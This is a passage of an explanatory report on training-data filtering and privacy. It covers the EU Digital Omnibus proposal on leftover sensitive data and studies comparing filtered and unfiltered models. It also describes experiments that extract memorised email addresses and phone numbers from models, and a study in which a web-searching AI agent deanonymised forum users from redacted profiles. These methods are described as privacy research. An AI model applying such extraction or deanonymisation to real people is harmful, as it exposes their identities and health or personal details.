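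The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, and the European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. Developers have to list the main datasets and the types of licensed and private data, and state whether they used data from their own users. For scraped text, they have to list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content taken from them, though smaller companies can list fewer. They also have to describe how they respected opt-outs and what they did to avoid or remove illegal content. The list of domains would help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its site, but it would probably not help the people in the village, since a small forum is unlikely to be in the top 10%.

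Neither document requires developers to report an error rate, so a company can truthfully answer that it removed personal information whether its filter found 95% of it or 5%. Even this level of disclosure is contested. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

### The EU proposal on leftover sensitive data

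The GDPR generally prohibits processing the sensitive facts listed in Article 9, and a developer that scrapes much of the web cannot avoid collecting some. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), a commentary by a privacy professional, points out that a strict reading would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws.

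The exception covers sensitive data that is left over in a training set or a model although the developer does not need it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, sets out three duties for the developer:

1. It must take appropriate measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing such data.
2. If it still identifies some in its datasets or its model, it must remove it.
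3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or reaching anybody else.

The draft's example of disproportionate effort is re-engineering a model to remove sensitive data it has memorised. A developer that needs sensitive data, for instance to build a diagnostic model, can't use this exception and has to rely on another, such as the patient's explicit consent.

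The exception is not yet law. The package's amendments to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its data protection part is moving more slowly. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that every line could still change.

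The Council's position keeps the exception but limits it to data that is in the training set incidentally. According to Cornelißen, developers would have to delete any sensitive data they find unless deletion is technically impossible, in which case they could protect it instead. In mid-2026, ztfr.eu reported that the Council also wanted to require regular checks that the safeguards work, and documentation of the safeguards and their results throughout the system's life.

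The Council's position also states that developers may process ordinary personal data, such as names and addresses, on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent. They would still have to weigh that interest against the interests of the people concerned, who could object. Under the February draft, developers should consider, among other things, whether they respect technical signals against AI use and limit the risk that a model will repeat its training data. An objection made after training may have little effect, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's data from a trained model, according to ztfr.eu.

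Critics disagree about what is wrong with the proposal. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. A coalition of civil-society groups, unions, academics and companies argues in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) that the package weakens fundamental rights in the name of simplification. ztfr.eu prefers the Council's version to the Commission's, but criticises it for leaving "disproportionate effort" and "effective protection" undefined. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the Council's changes on sensitive data as new safeguards that would allow its use in AI training. The exception permits something that current law arguably forbids, but attaches conditions to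 it.

### What the exception would demand of filters

Most of the filters in the table would help little with the first duty. Email addresses and bank account numbers are not on the Article 9 list, so masking them does not remove a sensitive fact, although it may make the person harder to identify. Only the Olmo 3 filter is designed to detect medical information about particular people, and the team ran it only on PDFs. To do the same for web pages, a developer would need a classifier like those Minamoto and colleagues tested.

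The second duty applies only to data that the developer identifies, so a developer that never searched its corpus would not have to remove anything. The first duty should prevent this, but only if regulators decide that appropriate measures include searching. Under the February draft, the exception takes account of a developer's ability to identify and remove sensitive data, so regulators may expect more of a large company than of a university.

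It is also unclear what counts as identification. Classifiers like ModernBERT also flag many harmless pages about illness and disability. If every flag counts, the developer has to delete those pages too. If only a confirmed disclosure counts, someone has to confirm it, either by running a model that needs more compute or by paying people to read the flagged pages.

If the final law requires regular checks and documented results, that requirement could matter more than the duty to delete. Developers cannot show that a filter works without measuring how much it misses, so the requirement could lead them to calculate the error rates they now leave out. But the proposal sets no minimum recall and does not require developers to publish the results.

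A good filter would still leave a lot of sensitive text behind. If names and sensitive facts are as common throughout Minamoto and colleagues' Japanese corpus as their sample suggests, about 560,000 of its texts disclose a sensitive fact about a named person. Even if their proposed two-stage filter found 82% of these, it would miss about 100,000. The developer would not know which texts these were, so it would need safeguards that also work on sensitive facts it has never found.

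## What knowledge does a model lose when a category is removed?

Researchers train twin models to measure how much the removed text mattered to the model, which a filter's error rate does not show. The twins have the same design and are usually trained on the same amount of text, but one is trained on the full corpus and the other on a corpus without the flagged text. The researchers then test both on the target domain, which is the knowledge the filter is meant to keep out, and on neighbouring subjects and general knowledge.

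A filtered model's low score is hard to interpret without a model trained the same way on unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, which was trained on genome data that excluded certain viruses. Later training on the missing genomes improved some of its abilities, but nobody knows how well it would have done if the original training data had included them.

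The twin studies below all removed a topic, such as medicine, or hazardous knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, and none removed private facts. This limits what we can learn from them about privacy, because thousands of pages explain what hepatitis is, while perhaps only one forum post says that Tom Reyes has it. A model can piece together a topic from pages that a filter missed, but it can't work out Reyes's diagnosis from pages about other people. The results on side effects should carry over better to privacy filters, because a model loses what a wrongly removed page would have taught it, whatever the filter was meant to remove.

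### Removing documents or removing tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while leaving biology in. Their models, trained on FineWeb-Edu, had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and disease, but excludes psychology, public health and childcare.

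Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering. Document-level filtering removes every page that a classifier labels as medical. Token-level filtering keeps the page and acts only on its medical tokens, either by masking or by removal. With masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a neutral marker, so the model never receives the original.

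Token-level filtering needs a label for every token, and people can't label millions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

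This was too slow for a whole corpus, so they trained a small classifier on the labels. It reads text in both directions, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to an illness or a computer program. Its F1 on web pages was 0.89. The document classifier scored higher, at 0.94, but on an easier task.

The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so removing the pages would also remove a lot of non-medical text. Only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens, so a document filter would also miss a lot of medical text scattered across the pages it kept. To test whether this mattered, Rathi and Radford trained a series of 521-million-parameter models, filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When document-level and token-level filtering made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the model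 with token-level filtering was better at predicting biology.

### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford express the damage as a compute slowdown. They measure a model's loss on medical articles, which is lower the better it predicts each next token. If a filtered model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain loss, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with a smaller amount *C*₀, then

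slowdown = *C* ÷ *C*₀.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document-level filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

The 7,000 figure is less reliable than the figure of 30. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it roughly does in this kind of training, the smallest model in the series used about 1/900 of the largest one's compute. The 7,000 therefore probably comes from extrapolating the curve to less compute than any unfiltered model in the comparison used. Rathi and Radford point out that masking acts directly on the quantity that loss measures, so they also tested the largest models on exam questions.

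The models trained with either kind of filtering scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, one Indian and one American. Their scores in other sciences and in the humanities did not noticeably change, but token-level filtering slightly lowered the biology score, which is unsurprising because biology and medicine overlap.

The models also wrote free-form answers to common health questions, and a larger language model graded them. With token-level filtering, correct answers became about ten times rarer according to the paper's text, or up to twenty times according to a figure caption. Many of the wrong answers were still fluent. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model answered contaminated food, while the model trained with masking answered "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". A developer who removes a subject therefore can't assume that the model will answer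 "I don't know" when asked about it.

When filtering starts also matters. In smaller models, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective, so a developer can't make up for an unfiltered start by cleaning only the last part of the corpus.

### Can a model refuse questions about a subject it never learned?

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise and decline questions about it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

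The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary questions no more often. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. Document-level filtering gave the worst result, because that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with token removal only has to notice that a question contains words it was never trained on. That is easier than judging what the words mean, but cruder. Models with token-level filtering were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably could not teach such a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

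This shortcut depends on the subject having its own vocabulary. Toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text, which may be why studies of toxicity filtering have had different results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Private facts also lack their own vocabulary. "Tom", "Reyes" and "hepatitis" all occur in other training text, so the test gives little reason to expect that a model trained without the forum post would recognise that it should refuse a question about Tom.

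### Removing hazardous biology

In the largest open experiment of this kind, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were a richer mix with more scientific papers. The team wanted to keep out biology that could help somebody build a weapon. They tested the models for such knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of exam questions that experts wrote as a safe proxy for it.

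The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on the target subjects. Pages with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus without further checks. The rest go to a ModernBERT classifier, which removes those that score above a threshold. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute used to train a model.

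O'Brien and colleagues give error rates for the blocklist but not for the classifier. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its precision on a real crawl may be much lower, because more than a third of the test documents belonged to the target category. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and only 0.94% remained flagged after the team also ran the classifier with a threshold of 0.5. If the classifier was right, only about one in nine of the documents the blocklist flagged was about the target subjects.

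Several of the models nevertheless used the blocklist alone for the main part of training and so lost the full 8.42%. The others used both stages with a threshold of about 0.01, which removes far more than a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the results, and guessing would score 25% on both hazard tests.

| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, options hidden | MMLU, a test of 57 subjects | Average of four general tests |
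|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

With the options hidden, researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. On this test, every filtered model scored close to chance. The multiple-choice scores fell by less, perhaps because a model can sometimes guess from the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, and that three other language models could all answer 32% of the questions from the options alone. The researchers left those questions out of the multiple-choice column, but the remaining options may still contain some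 clues.

Scores on general tests barely changed. Some filtered models have a higher average than the unfiltered one, but mostly because of one reading test, LAMBADA. Without it, all the averages are within about one point of the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the filters did no apparent net harm outside biology, so the models may also have lost some harmless biology knowledge.

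The general tests would not reveal everything the models lost, because losing thousands of pages like the ones the filter removed might not cause a single wrong exam answer. The pages it removed from the last part of training included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programming question about making compiled code harder to reverse-engineer.

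The filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that could be answered from a paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The same would presumably be true of private facts, so an assistant that can search the web or open a company's files could still find and repeat a diagnosis that was never in its training data.

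Anyone who can download a model can also train it further on the missing subject. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models acquired the hazardous knowledge much more slowly than models that had learned it and then had it suppressed. None of the defences worked when they combined further training with relevant text in the prompt.

### A good score on artificial documents

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar Anthropic experiment on knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To keep the two models' corpora equal in size, Anthropic drew the filtered one from a larger pool. Filtering lowered the score on hazard questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance (from 8.7 points to 5.8). Its scores on prose,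 code, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

This effect is smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, but it is hard to say why. Chen and colleagues describe their models only as medium-sized, and their unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that precise comparisons between filters are difficult because developers often do not report how much text they removed.

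Chen and colleagues' comparison of possible filters is the more useful result for anyone building one. They had no labelled examples of harmful web pages, so they had a language model answer hazard questions to produce harmful documents and ordinary science questions to produce harmless ones. On these artificial documents, a large model given written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, while a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

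Running the large classifier over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small one and tried adding the large one as a second step. The model trained on the doubly filtered corpus unexpectedly did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They ended up using the small classifier alone.

They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents, and that written instructions may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. Either problem could affect a privacy filter. Several of the detectors of personal identifiers and sensitive facts described earlier got their best scores on artificial text, and those scores may predict just as poorly what a model will learn after filtering, which only a twin experiment measures directly.

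### What missed documents do

Every filter misses some pages. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect of these misses in 64-million-parameter models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the category to remove. They had translated the stories themselves, so they knew the language of each one and could choose exactly what share of the Spanish stories to leave in the corpus.

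The filtered model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few stories remained. Even 1% of the Spanish was about 7 million tokens. A small share of a web crawl can also be a lot of text. O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus had about 410 million documents. If 0.94% of them were really on the target subjects and the blocklist missed 2% of those, nearly 80,000 would have stayed. Their filtered models still scored at chance when the options were hidden, so missed documents do not always raise exam scores. But those models were small by current standards, and a more capable one might learn more from the same documents.

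Rathi and Radford studied mistakes of both kinds by flipping their classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. Adding even a few errors made the filter much less effective, but further errors had less and less effect. Lowering the threshold could partly compensate, because the filter then caught nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of other text. Large enough models could learn the other subjects from what was left, although the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

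Rough labels were less of a problem. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. This is encouraging for privacy filters, because a token classifier might be able to use whole-text labels, like those of Minamoto and colleagues, to learn which part of a text is sensitive.

Researchers disagree about whether missed documents will matter more as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size, because the gap between filtered models and otherwise identical unfiltered ones widened. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, citing evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Both claims can be true, because larger filtered models in Rathi and Radford's experiments still got better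 at predicting medical text, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. A larger filtered model can therefore be further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still predict medical text better than a smaller filtered model. For hazardous or secret information, the concern is how much the model has learned, however far it trails an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

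Two groups have tried to make filtering less dependent on perfect labels. One of them, Shilov and colleagues, reserves a small part of the model for the target domain. Documents labelled as belonging to that domain can change only the reserved part, which the researchers delete after training. Documents that the classifier missed also tend to change mainly this part, so deleting it removes most of their effect. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish, but after the deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million.

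Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the removed documents as negative examples. They took out the most medical pages, up to 20% of all tokens, and at regular intervals during training adjusted the model to make the most medical of these pages less probable. They then measured how much the loss on correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. A larger increase means that the model knows less. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

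| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-level filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token-level filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document-level filtering with negative examples | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Filtering documents alone left much more medical knowledge in the model than the other methods did, even though it removed a fifth of the corpus. In the table, token-level filtering raised the loss on medicine by a factor of 2.4 and on biology by a factor of 2.3 compared with document-level filtering, so it removed more knowledge of both subjects but was hardly more selective. This suggests that the benefit of token-level filtering depends on where a developer sets the thresholds. It does not contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal damage to medical knowledge.

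Negative examples make a classifier's mistakes more harmful. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the model still learns from documents the classifier misses, and that when a harmless page is wrongly used as a negative example, the model loses the page and also trains against it. With private text, the developer would also have to keep using the records it wanted to leave out.

### If a privacy filter removes the whole topic

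None of these experiments shows directly what knowledge a model would lose if its training data were filtered for sensitive facts, so what follows is inference. The classifiers that Minamoto and colleagues tested often flagged pages that were only on a related topic, so the loss depends on how much of the text on that topic such a classifier would remove.

With a moderate threshold, a model would probably lose little general knowledge. The combined classifier of Minamoto and colleagues wrongly flagged about 1.9% of harmless texts, most of them presumably about illness, disability or crime. If those subjects make up a tenth of a corpus, the filter would remove roughly a fifth of the text about them. The remaining four-fifths would repeat most of the same general knowledge. Such repetition undermines a filter for hazardous knowledge, because the documents it misses can still teach what it was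 meant to remove, but here it helps the developer. When Fan and colleagues left out medical pages from opted-out sites, they found a similarly small effect, a drop of 1.6 points on a biomedical test.

The model would lose much more knowledge if a developer lowered the threshold to catch nearly every disclosure, since the filter might then remove almost everything about health. The closest guide is Rathi and Radford's document-level filter, which reduced a model's scores on medical exams to about the level of guessing. The damage to neighbouring subjects would depend on how broad the filter was. Shilov and colleagues measured this damage with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to match the filtered one. A negative number means that the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one, because more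 of its training was on that subject.

| Articles removed | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The wider filter removed hardly any more biology than the narrow one, but did far more damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A privacy filter that covered illness, disability and crime could similarly damage a model's knowledge of medicine, social care and law.

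Exams might also fail to measure part of the loss. Pages that resemble disclosures are more likely to be patients' stories, obituaries and court reports than textbooks. A model trained without these pages might still correctly answer questions about how doctors treat lymphoma but be worse at describing what it is like to live with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering one domain has large unintended effects in another.

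Removing the whole topic would still leave some private facts in the data. The remark about Tom Reyes's hepatitis is one line in a long thread about parking, and a classifier that judges whole documents by their topic would probably keep the thread. The model could then learn almost nothing about hepatitis but still be trained on the line saying he has it. A token-level filter could remove that line and keep the rest of the thread, but its classifier would have to recognise that the line discloses something about a particular man, which is harder than recognising a medical word.

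## Does filtering stop a model from revealing personal information?

Even if a filter misses the line about Tom Reyes's hepatitis, a model trained on that line may never repeat it. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training text, an ability researchers call memorisation. To find out what filtering achieves, researchers have to measure how often models reproduce personal details from unfiltered text, and how much filtering lowers that rate.

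### Measuring what a model can repeat

The usual test gives a model the text that came before a string in its training data and checks whether the model produces the string. Suppose a training page contains "For bookings, write to Ana Holt at", followed by her email address. Researchers enter those words and let the model continue with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the continuation contains the exact address, they count the address as memorised.

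Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran this test on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. To find identifiers in the Pile, they wrote a detector that combines pattern rules with further checks, such as rejecting a possible phone number if the area code does not exist or nearby words suggest a part number. They manually checked 1,750 matches from this detector and an older one. The new detector had found 483 genuine email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers, but only about 30% of its phone number matches were correct.

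They then gave six Pythia models up to 80 of the tokens that preceded each identifier. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the 483 identifiers exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with country code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
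| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models reproduced phone numbers only a handful of times, too few to show a clear trend.

The paper's abstract reports that memorisation increases with training, but the largest model's results barely changed between step 70,000, about halfway through, and the end at step 143,000. For this comparison, the team measured similarity by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to correct the model's answer by the length of the true string, then subtracting the result from 1. Even with ten-token prompts, the largest model averaged 0.34, but a wrong email address can score as much just by sharing the ending "@gmail.com" with the true one.

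Most users don't have a model's training text, so other tests use generic prompts. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving GPT-J-6B, another model trained on the Pile, a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails. The researchers had to check each address against the training data, because a model asked for an email address nearly always writes something that looks like one.

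### Memorised or guessed?

A model can sometimes guess an email address that was not in its training data, such as "john.smith@gmail.com" when the prompt mentions John Smith. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most reported leaks are guesses of this kind. They measured how much of each identifier was already in the prompt by dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two share by the length of the identifier.

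They tested models trained on mC4, a public multilingual corpus, in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt already contained on average 90% of the email address or 85% of the phone number. The prompt often included a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When the prompt contained less than half of the identifier, the success rate was close to zero.

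This weakens the 13.6% figure, because Subramani, Ghate and Diab did not separate guessable identifiers from the rest. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole figure, since nobody can guess an IP address from its owner's name, though a server log may contain a nearly identical address a line earlier. The models and corpora also differ, and the Pile includes the Enron emails, whose headers repeat the same addresses.

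The stricter test excludes addresses that closely resemble their owners' names, so it may also miss some that a model memorised. When Luo and colleagues asked for lists of phone numbers, the 13-billion-parameter model produced 2,074 that were in its training data. They consider this negligible because these were only about 0.3% of the numbers it produced, and much of the models' output in this test was generic and not tied to any particular person.

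### Tests on newer models

Pythia dates from 2023, and newer models seem to memorise less. Google tests its models by giving them 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether they produce the next 50. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 reproduced long passages much less often than earlier models, and an automatic detector found no personal information in the reproduced passages. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result for a test on more than 700,000 documents.

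This is encouraging, especially because the detector flags text very readily. But most randomly chosen passages contain no identifiers, and the test would not count a passage as memorised if the model completed an address correctly and then continued differently. The test is therefore weaker evidence about email addresses than one that targets them would be.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) more directly shows the effect of removing a person's details. The team trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, based on the design of Llama 3, and planted invented biographies in the training data. Each biography listed nine details, including a birthday, a university, an email address and a random identity code. The team inserted each biography between 0 and 256 times, chosen at random. The biographies with no copies show how well a model can guess details it has never seen, as it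 would have to if a filter had worked perfectly.

When the training text contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of it could almost always get the missing detail from an 8-billion-parameter model. An attacker who knew only the person's name succeeded much less often. The model memorised less when the same number of copies was spread through five times as much training text. By the end of training, a smaller model had forgotten biographies that appeared only in the first quarter.

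A single remark about Tom Reyes among trillions of tokens would therefore probably be hard to extract. Gossip that many people repeat is a greater risk, even if a pipeline removes duplicates. Wei and colleagues also trained models on differently worded versions of each biography, and the models still revealed the details. With many versions, an attacker who knew only the name could extract more from the larger model than when it was trained on exact copies.

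### What is left after scrubbing

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how masking identifiers, also called scrubbing, affects leaks. The researchers further trained versions of GPT-2 on court cases, company emails and reviews of health clinics. They generated about 4 million tokens from each model and counted how many of the identifiers in the training text appeared. In another test, they hid an identifier in a sentence and had an attack choose the right one from 100 candidates.

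They compared scrubbing with differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. The table shows their results for a 774-million-parameter model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

| Protection | Identifiers extracted | Right identifier chosen from 100 | Perplexity |
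|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 70% | 9 |
| Differential privacy | 3% | 8% | 14 |
| Scrubbing | 0% | 1% | 16 |

After scrubbing, the measured leak rate was 1%, no higher than random guessing would produce, but the test could miss leaks. Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the text and to look for leaks, so any name it missed in the training data would also go uncounted in the output. They cite a test on similar court cases in which a comparable tool found only 77% of identifiers. If the remaining 23% leaked at the unprotected rate, which was also 23%, a rough estimate is that 5% of all identifiers would still leak, more than the 3% measured for differential privacy.

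Scrubbing also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 9 to 16. Much of that rise probably comes from losing names and other identifiers, because the unprotected model's perplexity was already 14 when the team masked the identifiers it generated.

None of these experiments measured how often markers appear in a model's answers to users. A model trained on scrubbed text presumably learns to write a marker where a name or address would normally go. If a developer uses dummy details instead, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb, the model might produce fake addresses that look real.

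The way people's details are replaced seems to affect other software that processes the text. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) compared a name recogniser's labels on medical text before and after replacement. Agreement was 0.611 with realistic substitutes but 0.004 with markers, because the recogniser never labelled a marker as a name. On a task that used the whole document, markers lowered the score by 0.038, compared with 0.072 for substitutes.

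Differential privacy does not depend on finding identifiers. Google used it to train VaultGemma, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation in a test on about a million training samples. The method is weaker when the same information appears in many places. Lukas and colleagues point out that if several people write about Jane Doe's cancer, it can hide what each of them contributed while the model still learns the diagnosis.

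### Removing one address can expose another

Filtering can also change the risk for people whose details stay in the data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia passages, using each address once, and trained GPT-2 XL further on those passages. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and recorded every address from the training data that it produced.

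They then deleted those addresses from the data and repeated the training from the same starting point. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. The team needed four rounds of deletion before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check that this was not chance, the team retrained five models on the original data, and each revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

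Borkar and colleagues suggest that the newly exposed addresses were already close to being memorised. The original model had given them a higher probability than it gave to addresses that were never extracted. Once the most easily extracted addresses were removed, the model revealed the next most likely ones.

Adding addresses to the training data increased the risk too. The team trained ten models on growing shares of the same pool of addresses. The model trained on half the pool revealed 57 addresses, and the one trained on the full pool revealed 283. All ten training sets included the addresses in the smallest set, and models revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of those addresses when the training data also contained others from the pool. These figures come from sampling among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and the increase was less steep with greedy decoding.

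Similar text seems to explain at least some of the added risk. Some addresses that a model could not reproduce at first became extractable after it trained on later text containing the same names. For instance, a passage about one John might make it easier to extract another John's address from earlier in training. The team found 177 such cases. When they repeated the relevant part of training without the overlapping text, only 10 of these addresses became extractable.

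If adding addresses puts existing ones at risk, removing most of them should also make the ones a pipeline misses safer. But the results also suggest that deleting only a few, perhaps because their owners asked, may expose other people's. These effects could be much larger or smaller in pretraining, since the experiments trained repeatedly on small datasets. Even so, a developer who deletes some people's details and retrains should test the new model for everyone's details, including those of people who didn't request deletion.

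### A paragraph without names

Even perfect scrubbing leaves everything that is not an identifier. Suppose a filter has masked the name, place and date in this invented paragraph:

> NAME, a dentist in TOWN, plays the bagpipes and has twin daughters. In MONTH she began treatment for alcohol dependence.

Suppose also that one adult in 2,000 is a dentist, one in 5,000 plays the bagpipes and one in 50 has twin daughters. If these facts are unrelated, one adult in 500 million fits all three (2,000 × 5,000 × 50). In a country of 50 million adults, we would expect only 0.1 other people to fit by chance, so there is about a 90% chance that the dentist is the only one. Even with the town masked, a colleague who knows about the bagpipes and the twins would recognise her and learn about her treatment.

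Even ordinary details can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of recognition works. They took three random facts from each patient description in a set of medical exam questions, reworded the facts, and searched the scrubbed descriptions for the best match. They also estimated how much of the original information the matching description still revealed, and tested whether a language model could still answer the exam questions.

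| Treatment of the descriptions | Matched correctly | Information still revealed | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| A language model removes details and rewords the text | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| A language model repeatedly guesses personal attributes and removes the clues | 54% | 47% | 62% |

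The Azure tool removed little of the information, partly because exam descriptions contain few names. But it did only slightly better on real conversations with ChatGPT, where the attack matched 82% of scrubbed conversations and 97% of untouched ones. The strongest method in the table protected patients better, but it also removed details the model needed to answer medical questions.

In these tests the attacker already knew something about the person. Lermen and colleagues gave a web-searching AI agent nothing but a profile based on each user's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names, usernames and personal links removed. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. These users were probably easier to find than most, because they had all publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. But the agent also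 appears to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing.

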